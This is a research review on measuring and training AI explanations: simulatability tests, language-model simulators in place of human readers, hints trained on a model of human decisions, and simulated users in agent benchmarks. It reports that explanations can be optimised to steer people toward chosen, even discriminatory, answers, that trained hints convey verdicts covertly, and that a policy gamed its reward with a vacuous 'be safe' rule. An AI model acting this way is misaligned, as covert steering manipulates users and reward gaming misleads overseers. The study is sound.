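The model answers a question and explains its answer. A reader sees the question, answer and explanation, then predicts how the model will answer an altered question, called a counterfactual. The researchers ask the model the altered question and count the prediction as correct if it matches the model's answer, even if that answer is false. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, give the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim, explaining that all aquatic animals do. A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, it is right about starfish, but its explanation misled the reader.

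Readers can often predict an answer without any explanation, so a careful test also measures their accuracy without one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, combine the two measurements into a normalised gain:

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

A₁ is accuracy with the explanation and A₀ is accuracy without it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes 10 of the 30 points of error, a normalised gain of 33%. A negative value means the explanation misled readers.

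The test does not measure how convincing an explanation is. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites an earlier finding that models' explanations of their own answers readily convinced people, but that how convincing people found them did not correlate with simulatability.

### From human readers to language models

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), the first work to apply the counterfactual test to free-form written explanations, defined simulatability as how well humans can predict a model's outputs. It noted that an explanation might let another machine predict those outputs and still be useless to a person. When a language model, called a simulator, makes the predictions in place of a human reader, the test therefore measures whether the simulator can use the explanation.

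Researchers switched from human readers to simulators mainly because of cost. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of original and altered inputs. Five simulators predicted each model's answers with and without an explanation, making 1.26 million predictions in total, too many to collect from people.

Evidence that language models agree with human annotators offers only limited support for using them in place of human readers. Limpijankit and colleagues had people and GPT-4 Turbo check whether points from a model's explanation reappeared in its later news summaries and medical advice. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 between GPT-4 Turbo and individual people, and from 0.35 to 0.76 between people. But finding a point in a finished text is easier than predicting what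 a model will write, so a language model that matches people at finding points might not match them at prediction.

### Training on a simulator's score

Once a program can compute the score, a developer can use it as a reward. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) first did this in a setting that needs no reader. A language model learned to imitate biased coins and then had to state each coin's probability of heads. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability of its own flips under the bias it stated. For eight heads and two tails, stating 0.8 would give a reward of −5.0, and stating 0.5 would give −6.9. On coins left out of this training, the R² between stated and actual biases rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match.

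The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to describe when it refuses requests. The model wrote a short rule for a category of request, such as those that encourage discrimination, and separately responded to a request from that category. A jury of language-model judges, each prompted with a different ethical framework, scored whether the response followed the rule, and the average score was the reward. The researchers chose conflicting frameworks because they expected vague rules, unlike precise ones, to divide the jury.

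Training on this reward can change either the rule or the behavior so that they match. When Pres and colleagues trained only the rules, the gains carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a simulator from outside the jury, which predicted whether the policy would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. The original rules made its predictions slightly worse than no rule, with a normalised gain of −9%, while the trained rules produced a gain of 81%. The researchers did not test whether people could use the rules.

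In simpler versions of the training, the policy often ended up giving "be safe" as its principle in every situation. Almost any response is consistent with that rule, so the rule scores well, but it doesn't help a reader predict a refusal. More structured prompts, additional rewards and the jury helped to prevent this. The training requests also had to include some that the policy would refuse. Qwen3-8B complied so readily that its responses gave the jury little basis for preferring a precise rule about refusals to a vague one.

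A reward of this kind may also teach a narrower skill than intended. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts used questions with planted hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor favors answer B. Removing the hint shows whether it changed the model's answer, and the training teaches the model to mention the hint in its reasoning only when the hint changed the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues report in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026) that the method gained 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

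### High scores without the explanation

A simulator can score well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with ConSim, a test that Poché and other colleagues introduced in 2025. The model being explained is a text classifier, such as one that assigns an occupation to a short biography. The simulator reads a description of the task, 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, and explanations of how the classifier works. It then predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts. The explanations can be lists of influential words, written rationales, or "concepts", which are groups of words that describe patterns in the classifier's internal activity.

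The researchers selected texts so that the classifier labeled half of them correctly and half incorrectly. A simulator that always gave the correct class would therefore score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, simulators given the task and the class names but no examples or explanations scored above 0.7.

To score 0.7, a simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if it matches every correct prediction. The score is the average of the share of correct predictions it matches and the share of errors it matches. The simulator was given none of the classifier's predictions, so the two models probably tend to misclassify the same texts.

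Explanations added little to these scores. For three of the four simulators, concepts usually raised the score by one to three points, while written rationales did not reliably raise it. The fourth, Llama 3.1, did worse with explanations. The quality of the explanation also hardly mattered. One method associated dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another offered only words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the dentist class. On that set of occupations, the simulator averaged 0.712 with either method's explanations.

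On film reviews, simulators given only the task matched the true sentiment more than 90% of the time but the classifier only about half the time. They were evidently judging the sentiment of the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's answers. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

ConSim can block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that a simulator has to infer each label's meaning from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues then tested an explanation that deliberately gave only the name of each class, such as "surgeon" for Class_0, and nothing about how the classifier decides. It beat every real method, scoring 2 points above the best of them and 14 above no explanation. With the names, the simulator could again classify the texts itself. Banning the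 names from explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because synonyms and descriptions can also reveal them.

These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might use explanations better. The tasks were also familiar, and explanations helped most where the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. But people, like these simulators, can rely on their own knowledge instead of the explanation, and *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* warns that this is difficult to prevent.

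### The same explanations, given to people

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave the same explanations to people and to language models. The 50 original questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, had yes-or-no answers and required some background knowledge. Each had seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three, and the other four made a specific kind of change to the original. Twenty-eight student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models, predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-ups, first without its explanations and then with them.

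People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about seven answers in 350, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gained about 30 points and the stronger one, GPT-4.1, gained about 15 across the explanations of three models, including GPT-4.

Those gains are not directly comparable, because people had to answer every question, even if they were guessing, while the judges could decline and have the question marked wrong. In one condition, the weaker judge attempted 44% of the follow-up questions without an explanation and 77% with one. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 81% to 85%, but its overall score rose from 36% to 66%. If it had guessed at random instead of declining, its score would have risen from about 64% to 77%. That is less than half the gain in its overall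 score, but people's accuracy on the same kind of question fell by two points when they were given explanations.

The judges' predictions also differed from people's. The table shows people's accuracy and the share of each judge's predictions that matched theirs, before and after they saw the explanations.

| Follow-up question | People's accuracy | Agreement, weaker judge | Agreement, stronger judge |
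|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% → 54% | 53% → 54% | 56% → 60% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% → 47% | 47% → 44% | 44% → 54% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% → 58% | 61% → 56% | 64% → 74% |
| Changes an assumption | 36% → 40% | 35% → 30% | 34% → 60% |
| Adds a relevant fact | 76% → 82% | 78% → 82% | 66% → 48% |
| Replaces a key word | 76% → 80% | 74% → 74% | 60% → 48% |
| Changes a word like "all" | 82% → 84% | 74% → 74% | 72% → 52% |

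On average, the weaker judge agreed with people about 60% of the time and the stronger one about 57%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The stronger judge's agreement with people fell on the three kinds of question that people predicted best. Each row covers only about 50 questions, so the smaller differences mean little.

People's written comments help explain their small gain. People did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up, but struggled when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and in the follow-up, someone had modified the trophies to the right size, shape and weight. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

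### Why a bad explanation can help a weak simulator

The choice of simulator can determine whether explanations appear to help or harm. Karvonen and colleagues used an automated investigator to find odd behavior in models' responses and edit the prompts to test what caused it. In one case, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

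The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models to reproduce such findings as explanations of their own behavior. Five simulators, from Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits would change a model's behavior. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. Those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but hurt the strongest, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

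This pattern can arise from simple arithmetic. Suppose that following the explanations leads to the right prediction 65% of the time. A simulator that is right 55% of the time without them gains ten percentage points by following them, while one that is right 80% of the time loses fifteen.

Mayne and colleagues got more encouraging results. Explanations improved their five simulators' average accuracy for all 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, by 3.8 to 10.8 points (a normalized gain of 11% to 37%). Most of the decisions concerned short structured records, such as a patient's age, cholesterol and type of chest pain, and each altered input differed from the original in at most two features. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this may explain the different results, since they studied unusual behavior in response to open-ended prompts. Explanations from Karvonen and colleagues'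 untrained models didn't help either, which supports that reading. Mayne and colleagues also didn't use the most capable simulators available.

Even in the favorable setting, all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

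Most of the benefit also didn't depend on a model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the normalised gain was still 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. They take the small but consistent difference as evidence of self-knowledge. Hong and Roth found a similar pattern in reading comprehension (*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, 2026). Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning improved a simulator's predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24 points, and of other models' answers by about 18. Much of what helps a simulator is therefore general information about the problem, which a human reader may already have.

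### Making the test informative about people

The positive results show that explanations can contain information that some language models can use. They don't show that people can use it, and the one direct comparison suggests that people gain much less. A test without a no-explanation baseline can't show that the explanations helped the simulator, which may already know the task well enough to predict the answers without them.

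A leakage baseline is also necessary, because an explanation can raise the score by giving away the answer or the topic. For classifiers with hidden class names, the baseline can be the list of class names, which Poché and colleagues used. For written explanations, another model's explanation of the same answer serves a similar purpose. Poché and colleagues also recommend including extra cases that the explained model gets wrong, since a simulator can't predict those just by solving the task.

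Researchers should report results for several simulators separately, because an average could hide that an explanation helps weak readers and misleads strong ones. Simulators alone cannot show which of them the intended readers resemble. A novice may rely on an explanation that a specialist would reject, so researchers must draw their human sample from the people who will use the explanations.

That sample can be fairly small if the simulators gain ten points or more and the developer wants to test whether people gain a similar amount. By a standard calculation, about 350 independent predictions with explanations and 350 without would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 61% to 71%. Detecting a two-point rise would take more than 9,000 of each.

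## Explanations trained on a model of human decisions

A developer can try to avoid a stand-in with more knowledge than the readers it represents by fitting it to decisions people have made. Shu and colleagues built a simulator this way and trained a policy to write hints that scored well with it. They also trained policies on three other proxies for the same task and tested all the hints on people, so their results show how much the choice of proxy matters.

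### From 21,263 decisions to a reward

The task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short social-media post. The researchers collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. GPT-5.4 summarised each one and wrote a new post of about the same length from the summary. The researchers used 60% of the posts to build the simulator, 25% to train the policies and 15% for the final test, keeping each original in the same group as its AI counterpart.

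Each hint was a list of two to six points that began with "Look for", such as "Look for em dashes". Hints never gave a verdict, because the researchers worried that readers would adopt it. For the simulator's data, three commercial models each wrote a hint for every post, and the researchers kept the two that differed most. On a public website, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions and learned the right answer after each one. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They did better on human-written posts (61.2%) than on AI-written ones (41.2%), because they tended to answer "human".

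The simulator estimates S(a | x, e), the share of people who would give answer a after seeing post x and hint e. It gives the post and hint to Qwen 3.6, a language model with 27 billion parameters, and prompts it to predict who wrote the post. The simulator then uses the 5,120 numbers that represent this input in Qwen's last layer, not Qwen's answer. Five small neural networks each turn those numbers into a probability that a person would answer "AI", and the simulator averages the five probabilities. The researchers train only the small networks on the volunteers' decisions, because retraining a model as large as Qwen on so few decisions could lead it to memorise them. All five networks use the same numbers from Qwen, so they probably share some errors.

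The researchers tested the simulator on posts it had not learned from. Its log loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's actual answers) was 0.57, compared with 0.67 for a version fitted to the posts without the hints and 0.69 for always predicting 50%. The hints therefore helped predict people's answers much more than the posts did.

The simulator did less well at predicting which of two hints for the same post had led more people to the right answer. It was correct 64.1% of the time, counting ties as half, and 72.4% when the hints' success rates differed by at least 25 percentage points. But even a perfect simulator would have made many mistakes, because each hint's success rate was based on only about four decisions. If everyone had guessed at random, the success rates of two hints with four decisions each would still have differed by an average of 27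 points.

The policy is another copy of Qwen 3.6. It sees a post without its label and writes eight hints. Apart from penalties for length and for distance from the starting model, each hint earns

r = log S(a = y | x, e),

where y is the right answer. Raising the predicted chance of a correct decision from 10% to 20% adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 0.12. The logarithm doesn't change which of the eight hints ranks highest, but it makes badly misleading hints especially costly. To earn a high reward, the policy has to work out who wrote the post and then choose cues that will lead people to the same conclusion.

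### Four proxies compared on people

The other three policies started from the same model. One trained against a simulator built the same way but fitted to 21,263 decisions by Qwen rather than people. Another wrote a hint followed by its own verdict, and earned +1 if the verdict was right and −1 if wrong. The last trained on a reward model fitted to 18,891 comparisons, in which 1,819 people chose the better of two hints.

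In the final test, 1,277 participants made 14,789 decisions about 678 new posts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one kind of hint or to no hint. The percentages below are estimates of how often people were right, adjusted for differences between participants and between posts.

| Source of the hints | All posts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on simulator fitted to people | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |
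| Trained on simulator fitted to Qwen's decisions | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| Trained on the model's own accuracy | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Trained on people's preferences | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Untrained, prompt with examples | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
| Untrained, plain prompt | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| No hint | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Hints trained on the human-fitted simulator raised accuracy by 8.6 points more than the next best kind, far more than chance would explain. Most of that lead came from AI-written posts, where people given any other kind of hint were right less than half the time. Every kind of hint raised accuracy on human-written posts, but three kinds left people slightly less accurate on AI-written posts than they were with no hint.

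Adding data on human decisions to the prompt raised accuracy by only about two points over the plain prompt. This "prompt with examples" included earlier hints that had led everyone to the right answer and others that had misled most people. The best policy was trained with the same kind of data through thousands of scored attempts.

### A reader that already knows the answer

When Qwen did the volunteers' task with the same hints, it was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the volunteers. Both were 20 points more accurate on human-written posts than on AI-written ones. Qwen therefore shared the volunteers' tendency to answer "human", but unlike them, it could usually tell the two kinds of post apart.

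Shu and colleagues suggest that Qwen already knew enough to recognise AI writing. A reader with that knowledge often answers correctly whatever the hint says, so we can learn little from its decisions about which hints would help a reader who lacks it. Tests of explanations have the same problem when the simulator classifies the texts without relying on the explanation, and simulated students can know too much to show whether a lesson worked.

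A developer who relied on standard checks of fit would have chosen the simulator fitted to Qwen's decisions, which helped people less than the one fitted to people's decisions. The Qwen simulator had a log loss of 0.15 on held-out data, compared with 0.57 for the other. It is much easier to predict Qwen's decisions from Qwen's own features than to predict the decisions of a crowd of volunteers who are mostly guessing.

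The comparison may be somewhat unfair to role-playing. Shu and colleagues describe Qwen as acting as a human participant, but they only prompt it to judge the post and answer with one word. They don't tell it that the reader is a layperson or that such readers usually do no better than chance. A more careful prompt might have produced more realistic decisions. Still, people did five points better with hints trained on Qwen's decisions than with no hint, so those decisions contained some useful information.

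Training on the model's own accuracy failed for a related reason. The model identified the author correctly 85.6% of the time, but people given its hints were right only 54.7% of the time. The model could classify a post from its text alone, so training didn't require the hint to be useful. GPT-5.4 classified the hints by whether their cues suggested a human or an AI author, and fewer than 40% of the model's hints for AI-written posts suggested AI. Because the set was balanced, the model must have identified at least 71% of the AI-written posts correctly to reach 85.6% overall. On about three in ten of those posts or more, then, it would have given the right answer after a hint that suggested a human author.

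### Hints that people preferred

As intended, the preference-trained policy produced hints that people liked better. The 85 participants preferred them to the original hints in 62.2% of 550 comparisons. But people who read its hints were right only 3.8 percentage points more often than people with no hint, a difference that could be due to chance.

The reason is that the reward model could learn something from the preference data about what people like to read, but almost nothing about what would help them decide. For some AI-written posts, one of the two hints suggested an AI author and the other suggested a human. The first hint was more useful, but people chose it only 50.8% of the time. They had little basis for doing better, since someone who can't tell who wrote a post also can't tell which hint suggests the right author. People did favor longer hints, choosing the longer one 58.7%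 of the time when the difference was more than 50 words.

This result is stronger evidence against preferences as a proxy than Wen and colleagues' experiment on hurried judges, where the reward model lacked information that the raters had. In this study, the reward model used the same features and small-network design as the successful simulator, with nearly as much data, so the main difference was whether people had to pick a hint or make a decision.

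### How much of the predicted gain reached people

The researchers also recorded what the human-fitted simulator predicted for the final test. The table compares its predictions with people's unadjusted accuracy.

| What the policy trained on | Predicted | People | Prediction minus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator fitted to people | 71.2% | 63.7% | +7.5 |
| Simulator fitted to Qwen's decisions | 55.1% | 55.1% | 0.0 |
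| The model's own accuracy | 48.4% | 54.7% | −6.3 |
| People's preferences | 51.4% | 54.3% | −2.9 |

Shu and colleagues emphasise that the simulator's average error was only 4.5 percentage points. They compared the predicted and actual shares of "human" answers for each policy, separately for human- and AI-written posts, and averaged the eight errors, ignoring their direction. Their paper does not discuss over-optimisation, but the figures in the table show its usual warning sign, because the simulator overestimated only the policy trained against it. It predicted that this policy would lead the one trained on Qwen's decisions by 16.1 points, but the lead with people was 8.6. The policy's leads over the other two were less than half the predicted size.

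Selection on noise or systematic error could produce this pattern. The simulator might instead exaggerate the effect of hints in general, which would also explain why it underestimated two of the other policies. A general tendency to overestimate people is a poor explanation, because the simulator would then have overestimated all four policies.

People did much better with these hints than with any others, so the higher proxy score still reflected a real gain, and these results don't show that training had gone too far. The run was also short, with three passes over 1,130 posts. The researchers tested hints only from the final policy. To find the point where human accuracy begins to fall, they would need to test hints from several stages of a longer run.

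### Volunteers, timing and a second task

The researchers assigned participants at random, but they did not offer all seven conditions on the website at the same time. People who arrived in different weeks may have differed in ability or interest. The groups do seem to have differed in some way, since participants without hints judged about 18 posts each, while those with the best hints judged about 12. The statistical adjustment allows for variation between individuals, but it can't remove a difference between the groups that coincides with the kind of hint they saw. The groups were also very unequal in size, with 325 people reading the best hints and 97 reading the preference-trained hints.

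The participants were unpaid volunteers who chose to visit a site about detecting fakes, and the researchers collected no demographic information. A simulator fitted to their decisions may not match how other readers decide. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that a majority vote of five frequent users misjudged only 1 of 300 articles. Articles are longer than Reddit posts and may be easier to judge, but readers with that much skill would probably gain little from hints designed for people who are guessing. Hints for skilled readers would have to come from a simulator fitted to their own decisions.

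A second task makes it less likely that timing or some peculiarity of Reddit posts produced the result. Shu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 2,000 speeches from the US Congress, and participants judged whether each speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. The new simulator was fitted to 11,615 decisions by 2,413 people, about half as many decisions as before. In the final test, 480 people made 4,787 decisions and were right 61.7% of the time with the trained hints, 51.2% with hints from the untrained model and 50.7% with none. All three groups judged about ten speeches per person, so they look more comparable than the groups in the first experiment.

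The results on the speeches confirm that training on a human-fitted simulator can improve decisions. They don't show whether it works better than training on the other proxies, because for this task the researchers did not train policies on Qwen's decisions, the model's own accuracy or people's preferences.

### Steering without a verdict

The reward depends on correct decisions, whether or not the reader understands why they are correct. A policy can therefore earn it by conveying its own verdict indirectly. One AI-written post was written as if by a student who needed help with a project, and it included the sentence "I'm not looking for someone to do the project for me". The policy trained on the human-fitted simulator told readers to look for "carefully balanced disclaimers". The preference-trained policy cited the same sentence as evidence of "ethical boundaries common in genuine student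 queries". The sentence fits either description, so a reader who doesn't know what AI writing looks like can only rely on the adjectives.

The published figures suggest that this is most of what happened. After training on the human-fitted simulator, 81.4% of the policy's hints for AI-written posts suggested an AI author. In the initial data, people were right about AI-written posts 65.3% of the time when the hint suggested AI, and 37.3% of the time when it suggested a human. If the new hints had influenced people only through the direction in which they pointed, accuracy on AI-written posts would have been

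0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3% = 60.1%.

The actual figure was 60.7%. The same calculation gives at most 48.5% for the other policies, whose hints suggested AI less than 40% of the time. Their readers scored between 42% and 48%. So the direction of the hints is enough to explain the gain on these posts, even if the cues were no better.

This calculation doesn't prove that people learned nothing. Hints suggesting that a post is AI-written may work because they draw attention to real signs of AI writing, and GPT-5.4's classification of the hints is only approximate. But there is no sign of learning elsewhere in the results. Participants did not become significantly more accurate as they judged more posts, and the estimated improvement was about half a percentage point for every ten posts. That estimate combines all the conditions, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the best hints alone.

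People also had reason to trust the hints. The study's public page, Northwestern University's *AI or Human?*, told visitors that a hint would appear with each text "to help you decide". A reader who follows the hints does worse when the policy is wrong. The 37.3% accuracy with misleading hints is well below the 45.4% that people later achieved on AI-written posts without hints.

If correct decisions were the only aim, stating a verdict might work better. Someone who always followed the verdict of the model trained on its own accuracy would have been right about 86% of the time, 22 percentage points more than readers of the best hints. Withholding the verdict makes sense if readers know things the model doesn't, or if they need to learn to judge for themselves, but the experiment tested neither possibility. A useful comparison group would have seen only a sentence such as "this post may be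 by an AI", based on the policy's guess. If that group had done as well as readers of the full hints, the cues would have added nothing.

### Choosing the answer first

A model of human decisions can be used to steer people to any answer, right or wrong. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) had already shown this with a much simpler kind of explanation. With advice from an AI, participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a text was biased or toxic. The explanation gave each feature, such as age or occupation, a score for how strongly it supported the AI's recommendation.

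Li and Yin first collected decisions from between 42 and 80 people per task, 15 from each person. They fitted a small neural network to predict the decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. They then chose a target answer t for each new case and searched for the scores e′ that maximised

S(a = t | x, m, e′),

where m is the AI's recommendation. The only restriction was that the scores, added together, still had to support m. The search began from random numbers and had no access to the AI, so the finished explanation had no connection to the AI's actual reasons.

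One experiment used deliberately discriminatory targets. The income target was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman, and the reoffending target was "yes" for every Black defendant and "no" for every white one. The researchers compared the resulting decisions with those of people who saw standard explanations and the same AI recommendations. In both tasks, the difference between the groups' false-positive rates (how often people wrongly answered "high" or "yes") grew significantly (p < 0.05). For biased texts, where the targets depended on political leaning, the difference in false negatives grew (p < 0.01). The effect for toxic texts was marginal.

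The same method also improved decisions when the researchers steered people towards a better target, a statistical combination of people's independent judgments and the AI's recommendation. This combination was usually more accurate than either alone. People's accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks, but not in the toxicity task, where people with standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

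People's opinions of the explanations would not have revealed either kind of steering. In most tasks, participants rated the invented explanations about as useful and transparent as the standard ones.

The reward that Shu and colleagues used has the same form, with the correct answer y in place of t. A developer who substituted another answer would be training hints to lead people to that answer. Nobody has tested how well this would work with written hints, and the reward would conflict with what readers can see in the text. But the text offers little protection to readers who can hardly do better than guessing.

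### Testing people after the help is gone

A simple way to test whether AI help improved people's understanding or only steered their choices is to remove the help and test them again. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) did this with 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictitious characters. Participants made five choices alone, then 14 with or without AI support, then five more alone.

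The researchers used a model of human decisions here too, but to predict mistakes rather than score explanations. They fitted it to the choices of people without expert training and used it to find the wrong answer someone would most likely give. The explanation then compared the AI's recommendation with that answer. For example, if people would probably choose pilates for a character who wanted to lose weight, the explanation could be that running gives more of the cardiovascular exercise that helps with weight loss.

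In the final unaided test, people who had seen these explanations were right 47% of the time, after adjustment for their starting skill. Those who had seen ordinary explanations, which only justified the recommendation, scored 39%, and those with no AI support scored 32%. The comparison with no support probably overstates the explanations' benefit somewhat, because the researchers excluded people who performed near chance from the groups with AI support but not from the group without it. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

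The human model's contribution is less certain. Explanations that compared the recommendation with a random alternative led to a score of 41%, and the six-point difference was only marginally significant. Part of the benefit may come from comparing any two options. The test came immediately after the practice, so it didn't measure whether people retained the skill.

Training directly for understanding has proved harder than training for correct decisions. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used records of 142 people to train policies that chose what kind of help to give with each exercise decision, such as a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or nothing. The policies didn't write the explanations. Some policies were rewarded for correct decisions and others for correct answers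 in a later unaided test.

In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the policies trained for accuracy produced more accurate decisions than any other kind of support. The policies trained for learning were much less reliable, beating the accuracy-trained policies on learning only in the first experiment, and only among people who reported less enjoyment of effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the main limitation was the available kinds of help, since earlier research had shown that only one of them improved learning. Rewards for learning were also scarcer than rewards for accuracy, because every assisted decision can be scored immediately, while learning can be measured only when people answer without help.

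## How simulated users differ from real ones

Shu and colleagues' simulator only had to predict one decision about one post. To stand in for a person in conversation, a simulator must also be able to ask questions, supply details, object and give up. Developers of conversational assistants use a model called a user simulator, which writes the user's side of a conversation and sometimes rates the assistant afterwards.

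The usual simulated user is a role-playing simulator, a general language model whose prompt describes a person with a goal. The developer can add a persona, such as an age, an occupation or a way of writing, or include real users' messages as examples. A more expensive option is to fine-tune the model on records of real conversations, so that it learns to write the user's next message. General models start at a disadvantage because their developers trained them to be helpful assistants. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) gives this as the reason that the models diverge from real users, know too much and vary too little.

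The turns a simulator writes determine how hard the conversation is for the assistant, and its ratings determine what counts as a good result. Either can go wrong without the other. The simulated shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues both wrote turns and gave ratings.

### People in place of simulated customers

Two research groups used τ-bench, a test of AI customer-service agents, to measure how results with simulated people differ from results with real people. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap. The agent can look up and change records in a shop's or airline's database, and it has to follow the company's policies. The simulator receives instructions to play a customer with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent succeeds if it leaves the database exactly as it should be and its messages contain any information the customer's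 instructions call for.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they first ran each task in the retail set five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked three tasks at each level of success, from zero successful runs to five.

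The agent's success rate varied with the model that simulated the customer, even before any people took part. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with American participants. The difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On the tasks where every simulated run had failed, the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On the tasks where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. The average error across the six levels of simulated success, ignoring direction, was 15.1 percentage points. The researchers call this the expected calibration error.

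Some of the underestimate on hard tasks comes from defining difficulty by the simulated success rate. A simulated rate of zero can't be too high, so any success by people counts as an underestimate. Five runs are also very few. A task that the simulated customer would complete 20% of the time in the long run has a 33% chance of failing all five. Noise is a weaker explanation for the 21-point overestimate at the 60% level, because further runs of those tasks would probably have come out near 60% again, although each level has only three tasks.

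The simulator fitted some groups better than others:

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
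| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |

Each of the younger groups had about 40 people, who completed four tasks each. With so few conversations at each level, even a perfect simulator would show an error of around 5 points, so the differences between India, Nigeria and Kenya mean little. The gap between the two American groups was larger and widened with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American English. The first group was white and the second Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between them.

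Failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They judged the customer alone to be at fault in 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators, and the agent alone in about 24% and 49%. A developer who read only simulated failures would see more cases of an agent mishandling clear requests and less of the confusion that real customers bring.

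### An index of resemblance and an "easy mode"

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people in the United States. The people talked to a GPT-5.2 agent, together covering all 165 retail and airline tasks with three conversations per task. The comparison uses an index from 0 to 100 that averages six scores.

Four of the scores concern behavior: the customer's style, how the customer gives information, how the customer handles uncertainty, and how the customer reacts when things go wrong. Each averages several simple measures, such as the share of turns with a polite word. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, it earns

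100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

When the researchers compared groups of people with each other in the same way, people scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-5.1 scored 73.5. Four smaller models fine-tuned to simulate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

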